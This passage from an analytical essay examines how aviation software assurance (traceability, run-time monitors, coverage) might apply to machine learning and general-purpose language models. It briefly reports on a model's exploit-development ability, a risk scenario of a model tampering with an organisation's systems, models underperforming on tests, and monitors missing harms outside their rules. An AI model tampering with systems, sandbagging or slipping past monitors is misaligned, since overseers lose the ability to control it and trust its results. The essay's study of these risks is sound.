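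The problem occurred in their tests when an unfamiliar type of green LED got into the data. The autoencoder did not flag it because its measurements were like those of a blue LED and so did not look unusual.

Daw and Holloway describe another case, a neural network that monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft power supply. The researchers could not fully show intent or correctness, because they could not establish that their data were representative, but they established innocuity. This was possible because a component can be unreliable and still harmless if nothing dangerous depends on its output. Harmlessness was probably much easier to show because the study concerned a level D use. In such a case, innocuity depends more on the aircraft around the network than on the network itself. How far the idea applies to a general-purpose model, which has no single job or surroundings, is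 a separate question.

### Monitors and a safe fallback

Run-time assurance pairs the learned component with simpler software that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The simpler software monitors for problems and switches to a safe alternative when it finds one. The component may still contain surprises, as Cofer says, but the architecture should keep them from affecting the safety of the aircraft. Cofer counts this as the absence of unintended functionality, though the claim now applies to the whole system rather than to the component.

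A monitor can check several things:

| What it checks | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Inputs to the network | Conditions in which the network is known to perform poorly |
| Activity inside the network | Patterns linked to low confidence or poor performance |
| Outputs of the network | Values outside fixed limits, or inconsistent with each other |
| State of the aircraft | A position or movement that breaks a safety rule |

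Cofer's team demonstrated the idea with an aircraft taxiing on a runway. A network estimated the centreline's position from camera images, and the aircraft steered by that estimate. The safety requirement was to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway, preferably without unnecessary stops.

Three conventional monitors estimated how far the aircraft was from the centreline. One used GPS, another detected the painted line with ordinary image processing, and the third added up measured accelerations. The system used GPS by default, switched to the image monitor if GPS was missing or less accurate, and used the accelerations if neither was available. A contingency manager used the chosen estimate to command the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate. The team used formal specifications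 to generate the software that chose the monitor and the command, with a proof that this software was correct.

To simulate unexpected behaviour, the team deliberately trained the network badly, using only morning images, and then had it steer at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. They did so again with a network trained only on afternoon images and tested at noon. The slides show individual runs without failure rates, so they demonstrate that the monitors can work but not how reliably.

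For this job, the method has an important advantage over listing possible misbehaviours, because the network can affect the aircraft only by steering it and the monitors check where the aircraft is going. A hidden function could respond to a shadow, a vehicle or some pattern that nobody would think to test, but if it steered the aircraft towards the grass, the monitors could detect the deviation without knowing the cause.

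Cofer asks whether engineers can always define monitors and a fallback that are easier to verify than the learned component. An aircraft in flight needs a different fallback from a taxiing one, which can stop. The design in the team's next project, on collision avoidance, included a baseline avoidance function alongside the learned one. A monitor also enforces only the safety rules it was given, so it would not stop a harmful action that breaks none of them. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, examined run-time assurance among other methods and still recommends new AI-specific standards.

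### Reading runway signs at level C

Developers of a level C network need some way to address the statement coverage objective. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues worked through this problem for a system that reads airport signs from a camera image. Their earlier version only informed the pilot and was level D. The new version was level C because it could warn the crew or brake automatically if the aircraft was about to cross a holding position without permission.

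They added a second network and a safety monitor. Both networks look for the sign, and the monitor passes on the first network's answer only if it matches the second's. Different people developed the two networks, using different designs and programming languages. One network was trained on images made with the flight simulator FlightGear and the other on images made with X-Plane.

Dmitriev and colleagues then went through 23 objectives that level C adds to level D. They met 14 directly, addressed 4 by testing the trained model instead of the final code, and justified 5 through the two-network architecture. The results for the objectives closest to coverage were:

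| Objective | How the study addressed it |
|---|---|
| Develop low-level requirements | The trained networks themselves count as low-level requirements |
| Identify derived low-level requirements | Justified by the two networks and the monitor |
| Trace low-level requirements to high-level ones | Justified by the two networks and the monitor |
| Cover the low-level requirements with tests | Justified by the two networks and the monitor |
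| Achieve statement coverage | Justified by the two networks and the monitor |
| Confirm data and control coupling | Conventional analysis would work, but was outside the study |

The study argues that neither network alone can cause a level C failure, so each needs only level D assurance and is exempt from statement coverage. Engineers already use redundancy this way for ordinary equipment, and the study did not find a new way to measure coverage.

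This works only if the two networks do not make the same mistake at the same time. Luettig and colleagues point out that nobody has proved learned components can be independent enough. Using different simulators and developers should help, but both networks had to satisfy the same requirements. If those requirements omitted temporary signs at construction sites, for example, both networks might misread the signs in the same way. Their outputs would then agree, and the monitor would not detect the error.

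The monitor also tolerates fairly large differences in position. Each network draws a box around the sign, and the monitor divides the area of their overlap by the total area the boxes cover. Dmitriev and colleagues set the minimum ratio at 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95 percent of the time. Two boxes of equal size that share only half their area score $0.5/1.5 \approx 0.33$, which passes. A higher minimum would catch more errors but also suppress more correct answers.

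The team did check coverage of the data. The requirements called for images from three airports, in four kinds of weather, at four times of day, and across three ranges each of distance, camera height and sideways position. That makes $3 \times 4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 1{,}296$ combinations. The team tagged every image with the requirements it satisfied, so that reviewers could trace from requirements to images and back, and see which requirements had few images.

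These tags restore some of the traceability that a network lacks, but they link requirements to images, not to the network's weights. They also cover only the features somebody chose to list. Two images with identical tags can differ in thousands of pixels, and a network may respond to an untagged feature.

### Standards and approvals in late 2026

Machine learning still has no equivalent of DO-178C. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, has been working on one since 2019. The draft, known as both ED-324 and ARP6983, drew about 1,800 comments in its first ballot, and the committee hoped to publish it in June 2026, according to August 2025 slides from SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

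The first issue will apply only to levels C and D, and only to models that developers train by supervised learning and then leave unchanged. The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. A second issue should cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worries the standard may not arrive in time for the agency's new rules. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on the development process and pays too little attention to the finished model. That objection matters because developers could follow every step for collecting data and training and still produce a model with unintended functions.

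In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed AI rules, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA also released a draft of its technical guidance that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and what it calls advanced automation, in which a person may be remote or absent.

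Until the rules are final, EASA can set special conditions for individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals under such conditions before the end of 2025. They document one agreement in detail, the FAA's on the cruise-level adviser. In 2024, Luettig and colleagues wrote that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, even in their entertainment systems.

The proposed European rules cover systems that assist people or work with them, and models built by supervised or unsupervised learning. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, EASA plans to extend the framework to generative AI later. The systems that aviation has assessed so far perform narrow tasks, such as choosing an altitude or reading a sign, and their developers can at least try to write down the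 conditions in which the systems will operate.

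## Whether a general-purpose model's capabilities trace to any requirement

A network built to read runway signs has a requirement to do so, even if nobody can trace that requirement to particular weights. A general-purpose language model has no such single job, and no document lists every task it should be able to do. If an unintended function is any function that no requirement covers, nearly everything such a model can do is unintended.

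That conclusion depends on what counts as a requirement. Developers make many deliberate choices about their models, and some might serve as requirements.

### What could serve as a requirement

| Candidate | What it specifies | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Predict the next piece of text | Fits every capability equally well |
| Choice of data | What the model learns from | Developers collect much of it in bulk |
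| Reinforcement learning tasks | Problems to solve, with a score for each attempt | Skills carry over to other problems |
| Behaviour specification | How the model should act | Concerns conduct more than ability |
| Product claims | What customers can expect | The developer may write them after testing the finished model |

The training objective is the weakest candidate for a requirement to which a model's capabilities could trace. Predicting the next word is not specific to any one task, so the model's abilities in French and in programming trace to it equally.

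The choice of training data shows more specifically what a developer wants a model to learn, but only for some of the data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a language model announced in April 2026, describes the training data as a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. A company that buys a set of chemistry problems presumably wants the model to learn chemistry, but when it uses a program to collect millions of public websites, it expresses no such intention about any one of them.

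Reinforcement learning tasks are the closest equivalent to the low-level requirements of DO-178C. A task that gives the model a faulty program and rewards the model when all the program's tests pass is clearly a request for debugging.

Anthropic also publishes a constitution, which describes how it wants its models to behave, and tries to instill its values in the later stages of training. A specification of this type can require a model to refuse to help with a cyberattack, but a model that complies may still be able to carry one out. The specification therefore neither requires the capability nor rules it out.

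Companies name capabilities directly in their product claims. Anthropic, for example, lists software engineering, reasoning, computer use, knowledge work and research assistance among the strengths of Mythos Preview. But a company can write such claims after testing the finished model and seeing what it does well. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) points out that DO-178C lets engineers produce requirements and code in any order, as long as the final set is consistent. A requirement can therefore be written after the model is built, but if it only copies what the model was seen to do, it is no better than the requirement that copied the maintenance branch in the spoiler program.

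### Writing programs, which the developer trained for

According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic trained the model in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. Coding is therefore well traced by the standards of a language model. It can be linked to a higher-level product claim, to training tasks that require it, and to tests, since Anthropic reports results on several software engineering benchmarks.

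"Software engineering" is a poor requirement by the standards of DO-178C, because it covers everything from a web page to a flight control program and nothing connects it to particular weights. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that developers generally can't provide more detail. If engineers could break the job down far enough to write low-level requirements, they could program the parts by hand, and people use neural networks mostly where that has failed. A developer can still divide coding by language or type of task, but those categories don't describe how the model does the work.

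### Exploiting software flaws, which came with general improvement

An attacker usually has to find a vulnerability, a flaw that could let somebody misuse a program, and then develop an exploit, a working method of taking advantage of that flaw. Mythos Preview turned out to be very good at both. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

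In one of Anthropic's tests, models received 50 groups of crashes in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, and had to turn one into an exploit that read a secret and copied it elsewhere. Wiblin (2026), in *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 72 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. The test left out some of the browser's usual protections, and nearly all the successes relied on the same two bugs. Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models when Anthropic removed those bugs.

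Accounts of where this ability came from differ slightly. Anthropic attributes it to the model's "strong agentic coding and reasoning skills" ("agentic" means that the model works through a task by itself). *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* goes further, stating that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks. Wiblin more cautiously writes that Anthropic had "mostly" been improving the model's intelligence and coding, and that the cyber skills came along "somewhat incidentally". Anthropic's statement is compatible with either version, so an outsider would need the list of training tasks to determine which is correct.

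If the stronger version is right, we can trace the cyber ability back to coding skill, then to the coding tasks, and then to the product claim. But this chain explains how the ability arose, while a backward trace is supposed to record why something should exist. The forgotten self-test in the landing-gear program also has a good explanation, but no requirement calls for it. On this reading, exploit development was an unrequested capability when it appeared, even though its cause is fairly well understood.

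Exploit development later became a capability that Anthropic offers to customers. Anthropic gave selected partners access in April for defensive work, and in October it launched an expanded programme with three tiers of access to advanced cyber capabilities for qualifying security professionals. A reviewer who traced the capability in October would therefore find a parent requirement that was missing in February, when an early version of Mythos Preview first went into internal use. In DO-178C terms, this resembles a derived requirement that the team wrote late. It is more defensible than a copied requirement because Anthropic examined the danger and restricted access before offering the capability.

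### Solving old ciphers, which users discovered

In 1809 one of Napoleon's generals received a coded letter about the positions of French and allied troops. Nobody read it in full for more than 200 years. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, describes how Carter Church, an AI engineer, solved it in six hours with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Church needed to know "very little" about codebreaking or the period. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers and checked the solution, said in October that people had cracked most of the list with AI since mid-September.

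Some claimed solutions are less certain than others. Schneier (2026) reported in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* that another Anthropic model had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes, and a reader responded with a link to a claimed refutation. But there are so many solutions that the general ability is hard to doubt.

Codebreaking is harder to trace to a requirement than exploits are. GPT-6 Astra presumably learned from the many web pages about ciphers, but collecting web pages in bulk does not amount to requesting codebreaking. OpenAI may also have included cipher puzzles among its training tasks, but a tidy puzzle is very different from the material Church started with. That was one blurry scan from a 1969 French Army journal, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026). The model both transcribed the marks and broke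 the code, which different specialists usually do.

Each part of the job might trace to its own parent requirement. A developer could easily require a model to read difficult images, know French, and do the searching and testing that Schneier considers AI good at. But nobody is known to have asked for the combination, and tracing one skill at a time would not reveal that. The fraudulent letter from a bank manager raised the same problem for feature coverage.

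By contrast, historians trained an AI system specifically to transcribe 14,600 Latin pages from the medieval archives of Notre Dame Cathedral in Paris. Transcription was its stated task, and success was measured directly, with 88 to 94 percent of characters recognised correctly. Some codebreaking with AI is just as deliberate. La Nación's *La IA al rescate de la historia* (2026) describes a team of cryptologists and linguists who use AI on thousands of coded documents. The same task can therefore be a requirement for one system and an unrequested capability of another.

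### Narrow and broad requirements

The result of each trace depends heavily on how somebody words the requirement:

| Requirement | Writing programs | Exploiting software flaws | Solving old ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fix faulty programs" | Partly traces | No parent | No parent |
| "Be good at coding and reasoning" | Traces | Arguably traces | Arguably traces |
| "Be generally useful" | Traces | Traces | Traces |

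If the requirements are narrow, almost all of a model's capabilities, including most of those customers value, trace to no requirement. A model might write a good wedding speech although no training task mentioned weddings. In aircraft software, a line of code that traces to no requirement stands out because nearly all the other lines trace to one. When so few of a model's capabilities do, the lack of a requirement is no longer a reason to suspect any one of them.

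Even with narrow requirements, orphan capabilities could stay if they are harmless, as the innocuity property allows. A reviewer could quickly approve those involving wedding speeches or Napoleonic ciphers and spend the time on exploits. This is probably the best use for a list of orphans. But the reviewer needs the list first, and then has to judge the impact of each capability without knowing who will use the model or what for, because a general-purpose model, unlike the battery monitor, can end up connected to almost anything.

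A requirement can be so broad that tracing capabilities to it excludes nothing. If a model is required to be generally useful, even the ability to forge a letter from a bank traces to that requirement, because forgery is useful to somebody. Aravantinos and Diehl describe the same problem with a requirement to recognise obstacles "in urban context". Every picture in the training set shows a city, so every picture traces to the requirement, and the trace gives no reason for including any particular one.

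The best way to defend a broad requirement is to add limits to it. Anthropic sorts risky requests to Mythos Preview into three classes: prohibited uses, such as developing computer worms; high-risk uses that can also be legitimate, such as developing exploits; and everyday security work, such as detecting vulnerabilities. A requirement like "be generally useful, but do not build worms" excludes some behaviour and fairly describes what developers seem to want.

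However, these limits apply to uses, while tracing can only classify a capability as a whole. The same skill finds flaws for defenders to repair and for attackers to exploit. The limits also cover only harms that somebody thought to write down. A reviewer who checks capabilities against them is checking whether anybody has forbidden a capability rather than whether anybody wanted it, so a dangerous capability that nobody foresaw would pass.

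Developers ask for coding ability, so it is too strong to claim that all of a model's capabilities are unintended. But however the requirements are worded, "no parent" does not mean the same thing for a model's capabilities as it does in DO-178C.

### Tracing to data and decisions instead of text

Aravantinos and Diehl try to avoid the problem by changing what engineers trace. They suggest that the training data, network design and training settings together replace low-level requirements, because the training software needs them to produce the network.

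They then add a layer between the broad requirement and the data, which they call a domain coverage model. For a system that recognises obstacles in cities, the model might divide "urban" into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Engineers link each picture to a part, and each part to the requirement. A part is too coarse to justify any of its pictures if too many link to it, and too fine for the data to cover if too few do. The engineers may adjust the divisions after seeing the data.

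A language model developer could apply this to reinforcement learning tasks. Each task would belong to a category, such as repairing Python programs or summarising contracts, and each category would need a reason to exist. This backward trace could exclude some tasks. If a reviewer found tasks about growing viruses that no product needed, the developer would have to explain or drop them.

Tracing the training data can catch unwanted data, but not an unwanted skill that the model learns from legitimate data. If Mythos Preview learned to write exploits from ordinary coding tasks, each task traces to a legitimate request for coding, and a review of the data would find nothing wrong. A reviewer for the SAFECOMP conference, which rejected the paper in 2019, made a related objection that the method gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirements.

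Aravantinos and Diehl also considered linking each weight to the training examples that influenced it most, but dismissed this as useless in practice because nobody could interpret a single neuron. They proposed tracing the engineers' decisions instead. Engineers keep every version of the network, link each to the one before, and record a measurement that shows the new version is better. This could help establish when a new capability appeared. The jump from 1 to 72 percent on the Firefox test, for example, happened somewhere between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and saved versions from the training run could narrow it down further. But the record contains only what the engineers chose to measure, so a codebreaking ability would not show up in it unless someone had tested for codebreaking.

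The proposal covers only supervised learning on a fixed set of data. Aravantinos and Diehl admit that a developer could also cheat by hiding the intermediate versions. Even an honest developer's records can be wrong. Wiblin quotes Anthropic's disclosure that, because of a technical error, the code that scored the model's work had access to the model's private reasoning in about 8 percent of reinforcement learning episodes. A trace to the intended tasks would have described that training incorrectly, since the score may have depended on reasoning it was not supposed to include.

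### From a feared harm to a test

Developers do keep one kind of trace in their safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they will test for before releasing a model. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic assesses four risks for Mythos Preview: known types of chemical and biological weapons, new types of such weapons, misaligned models, and automated AI research. For each, the company describes how the harm could happen and then tests for the abilities involved. Its separate report on misalignment, for instance, starts from a hypothetical scenario in which a model with broad access inside an organisation tampers with that organisation's systems or decisions, and then examines what Mythos Preview can do and tends to do.

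This is a forward trace that starts from a feared harm instead of a requirement. It can establish whether the model has a capability on the list, but safety frameworks have no backward trace, in which someone starts from the model's capabilities and traces each one back. The tests can all be completed without anyone examining an unlisted capability, for the same reason that complete requirements coverage missed the self-test at 1,234 feet.

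The handling of Mythos Preview is an imperfect example of this. Anthropic held the model back from general release mainly because of its cyber skills, but notes that the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy's requirements. Cyberattack is not among the four risks, and the company reported on it separately. The decision followed from what the model did to real software. By then, the model had solved all 35 challenges in one standard set of security tests on every attempt, so those tests could no longer measure the limits of its ability.

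Still, the company did test for cyber skills. The UK's AI Security Institute has also tracked them since 2023, with tests that grew from questions in a chat to simulated attacks on whole networks. People therefore foresaw exploit development, even if nobody asked for it. The strongest argument for forward traces is that they direct limited testing time to the worst harms people can imagine, and some of those harms do become possible. Nobody had reason to list skill with ciphers from the Napoleonic wars as a danger. Leaving it out did no harm, but another capability that nobody expected might be harmful.

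### Predicting capabilities from past progress

The list would matter less if developers could forecast what their next model will be able to do. They can forecast some of it, because overall progress is fairly regular. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, mostly tests of exploit development, into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Someone extending the trend would have correctly expected cyber capabilities to improve, but would have expected Mythos Preview's abilities around November 2026 instead of April, leaving defenders about 7 months less to prepare than the forecast implied.

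Anthropic made a similar calculation for general capability, using hundreds of benchmarks and about 300 models. It fitted one line to its earlier models and another to its recent ones, and divided the slopes:

$$\text{slope ratio} = \frac{\text{recent rate of improvement}}{\text{earlier rate of improvement}}.$$

The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the first line ended and the second began. The range is wide partly because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

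Both calculations use release dates, not model size or the computing power used to train it. A prediction based on size alone might have been poor for this model, since Anthropic attributes the faster progress to particular advances by its human researchers. It has not published what those advances were.

It can also be unclear when a capability arrived, because people may not have spent enough on earlier models to reveal it. Epoch AI found that reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found one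 minor vulnerability in it.

Trends like these exist only for capabilities that somebody has already named and built a test for. Forecasters could have predicted progress on historical ciphers if they had collected some, perhaps starting with Tomokiyo's list, and tried each new model on them.

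## Searching for capabilities that nobody listed

Forecasts and safety frameworks both start from capabilities that somebody has named. To find the others, testers have to give the model many varied tasks and see which ones it can do. The search has five steps:

1. Generate tasks, including some that have nothing to do with the developer's plans for the model.
2. Run the model on them with serious effort to draw out its ability.
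3. Group the tasks it solves into capabilities.
4. Compare these with the list of requested capabilities, however broadly the developer has worded it, and review whatever is missing from the list.
5. Decide when to stop.

Engineers using structural coverage analysis can easily measure how much their tests have missed, because they know how many statements and decisions the program has. Testers of AI models have to estimate this, because nobody knows how many kinds of task a model can do.

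### Tasks that one model invents for another

People often explore a new model by trying whatever comes to mind. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, automated this by having one model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject". Both can be the same model. Their program repeats this loop:

1. It shows the scientist a random sample from an archive of earlier tasks. At the start, the archive contains only trivial ones, such as repeating a greeting.
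2. The scientist proposes a new family of tasks as Python code, with instructions and a scoring method. It checks how easily the subject solves them and adjusts the difficulty.
3. The scientist compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive, and discards it if it isn't "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the tasks several times, reasoning step by step. Code scores the answers if there is a single correct one, and otherwise GPT-4o judges them.
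5. The program records a capability if the subject succeeds consistently, or a failure if it fails consistently, and adds the tasks to the archive.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, at about 10 cents per task. GPT-4o solved a new logic puzzle with 17 clues. But when told to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it failed to replace "dog".

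Human reviewers judged 92.2 percent of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores mostly agreed with theirs (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect), but passed wrong answers more often than they failed right ones. False passes waste reviewers' time, but in this kind of search they do less harm than false failures, which hide capabilities. Agreement was worse on tasks that people found very difficult, and a dangerous new ability may well involve such tasks.

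After 5,000 rounds, about 20 percent of proposals were still new, so the search was far from finished. Lu and colleagues then made Claude Sonnet 3.5 the scientist and kept GPT-4o as the subject. This produced 2,873 new tasks in 46 groups, many of them more abstract or interdisciplinary, such as designing a language for a species that navigates by echoes. Repeated runs with the same scientist gave similar collections of tasks. Lu and colleagues present this as a sign of stability, but it also suggests that a second run will miss what the first one missed. They recommend using several different scientists.

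The tasks were also limited to a single exchange of text. This form of the search could not have found the skill used to decode the Napoleonic letter, because that task started from a scanned image.

Reviewing the results by group is quick but can hide important individual tasks. A group called "code generation" would match a requirement for coding skill even if one of its tasks was to write an exploit. At five minutes each, one person could read all 1,330 tasks in about 111 hours, which is feasible for a company releasing a large model. Lu and colleagues had the scientist write a summary report instead, but found that people were still better at picking out the most surprising examples.

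Later systems choose their tasks differently. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) used a model to divide mathematics into 10 areas and 78 capabilities and write 8,529 tasks for them. To save money, the method can test a few capabilities, predict the scores on the rest, and next test the one whose prediction is most uncertain. The prediction assumes that a model performs similarly on capabilities with similar descriptions. This maps a known subject in detail at low cost, but the assumption is least reliable for the isolated, surprising skills that a search for unrequested capabilities is meant to find. The method also considers only capabilities that the task-writing model listed in advance.

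*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) is closer to the original loop. It adapts each new task to the difficulty of an earlier one and sometimes requests a completely new task instead of a variation.

### Experts and users

Human experts testing a model can notice things that no scoring program would flag, and follow them up over days. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, includes this kind of testing. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits them to open-ended testing that looks for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties".

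The chapter also specifies that testers should have relevant expertise and, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions, since a model may refuse a task it is able to do. It describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. Companies must normally also bring in independent evaluators, unless they can show that the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or cannot find anyone qualified.

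However, the open-ended testing is meant to help understand a risk that the company has already identified. Companies must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. They must also look for others, but the tests still start from a feared harm, as they do under the developers' own safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes open-ended assessments in which outsiders apply their own methods, but these examine claims about a model's safety, so they also start from something already written down.

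According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

Users run a much larger search without meaning to. They try tasks that no tester would think of, and they bring their own documents, tools and expertise. Users found the skill with historical ciphers this way. The Code therefore requires monitoring after release, and its examples include collecting feedback, paying people who report problems, watching public forums and known malware, and analysing usage records in ways that protect privacy. Independent evaluators get free access to the released model, and the company normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

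Monitoring can reveal a dangerous capability only after users have access to it. Users who find a harmful use may also have good reason to keep quiet. A company that publishes its model's weights has no records of use on other people's computers. Monitoring is therefore better at finding harmless surprises and widespread misuse than at catching the first serious attack.

### Why a failed attempt is weak evidence

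A failure shows only that the model could not do the task with one particular prompt, set of tools and number of attempts.

Extra attempts alone can make a large difference. If a model solves a problem in 20 percent of attempts, it has a $1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67$ percent chance of solving it at least once in five. This measure, called pass@5, is fair when a user can easily check the answers, as with a program that either runs or crashes. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares the methods of eight developers, lists pass@5 results among the reported ways of drawing out ability. Lu and colleagues only had the subject model reason step by step, a method they call lightweight, so some of the failures in their archive could be successes with more effort.

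Better tools can also help, for example by letting the model run its own code and correct the errors. Fine-tuning can help too, as it may teach the model to apply knowledge it already has. Under the Code, testers should match the methods malicious users could realistically use and the tools the model will have in normal use. Matching malicious users is demanding, because an attacker who gets the weights can fine-tune the model for months.

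There is no clear point at which testers have tried hard enough. If a model becomes good at breaking ciphers after a few dozen examples, it presumably had most of the ability already, but if it needs a million, the testers have probably taught it the skill. A model may also underperform on tests for reasons other than lack of ability, and the Code calls for methods that reduce this risk.

### What a run of clean trials shows

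Suppose testers run $n$ trials and never see a certain capability. If it appears in a fraction $p$ of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance of missing it every time is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still have a 5 percent chance of going unseen satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This gives an upper bound at 95 percent confidence:

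| Trials without a success | Upper bound on the rate | Events this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

The true rate may be zero, but the trials cannot show this. A billion uses is also realistic, since companies' models process billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

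The bound applies only to the way the testers ran the trials. If their prompts bring out the capability only a tenth as often as a determined user's would, then even after 3,000 clean trials, that user could still succeed in up to 1 percent of attempts. Someone also has to recognise the capability when it appears, which is straightforward for a working exploit but not for something nobody has thought of.

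### Types that appeared only once

The second calculation doesn't require testers to say what they are looking for. They sort the results into types, count the types that appeared exactly once, $f_1$, and divide by the number of trials:

$$U \approx \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

The Good-Turing estimate of $U$, the chance that the next trial will produce a type not seen before, is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of trials. If 40 types appeared once in 1,000 trials, the estimate is 4 percent. Each of those 40 types came from a single trial, which would have produced a new type if it had come last. This is true of 4 percent of the trials, and there is no reason to expect the next trial to be very different.

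The 4 percent is a share of trials, so the testers cannot work out from it how many types are missing. There might be 40 missing types that each appear once in 1,000 trials, or 4,000 that each appear once in 100,000.

Ecologists use the number of species they have caught only once or twice to estimate how many they have not caught. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this method to fuzzing, which is testing a program with huge numbers of automatically altered inputs. In the paper's example, a fuzzer tests a library that decodes images, and a species is a path through the code together with whether the program crashed.

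| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen exactly twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 0.0007% | 0.00008% |
| Estimated share of all paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

The last row uses another ecological formula, which estimates the number of missing species as about $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_2$ is the number seen exactly twice. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, and the formula gives $447^2/140 \approx 1{,}430$ still missing. Böhme suggests continuing at that point and probably stopping after 24 hours, when finding a new path would take about 1.3 million more inputs.

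The second estimate was somewhat optimistic. It implied a total of about 5,200 paths, but after a week the fuzzer had found 5,392, still without crashing the program.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if no error has appeared, the Good-Turing estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose one. For crashes alone, the $3/n$ rule gives a tighter bound, about 0.000002 percent after 24 hours. But the Good-Turing estimate covers new behaviour of every kind, including kinds that no detector would recognise as errors, so it is better suited to capabilities nobody listed.

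### Counting what a language model knows

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied a related estimate to language models. They asked a model 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems, checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, merged different names for the same theorem, and counted how often each appeared. ChatGPT-4o produced 702 distinct theorems, and Li and colleagues estimated that it could name 1,189. An older model, ChatGPT-3.5, produced more theorems (868) but had a lower estimated total (1,064).

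These totals predict what would happen with 100 times as many answers, which is much harder than predicting the next one. The classical formula for the new types in the next $tn$ trials is

$$t f_1 - t^2 f_2 + t^3 f_3 - \cdots,$$

where $f_s$ is the number of types seen exactly $s$ times. With $t = 100$, $f_1 = 40$ and $f_2 = 20$, the first two terms are 4,000 and −200,000, so a small change in the counts can swing the result wildly. Li and colleagues use a smoothed version that shrinks the later terms. It is more stable, but nobody has a true count of the theorems a model knows to compare it with.

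Theorems are a favourable case because they have names and are listed in reference works. Even so, the result depends on what counts as a theorem. ChatGPT-4o had already produced 59 percent of its estimated total, but this share fell to 40 percent when Li and colleagues also accepted lemmas, laws, formulas and similar results.

Capabilities have no such list, and their boundaries are much less clear. The search by Lu and colleagues found 1,330 tasks in 25 groups. If each group is a type, the Good-Turing estimate is that nothing is missing, because every group contains more than one task. If each task is its own type, every type appeared once, and the estimate is that the next task will certainly be new. Testers can define types at a level in between, such as "breaking a substitution cipher", but they should choose the level before they see the results and report the estimate at more than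 one level.

### When the sampling assumptions fail

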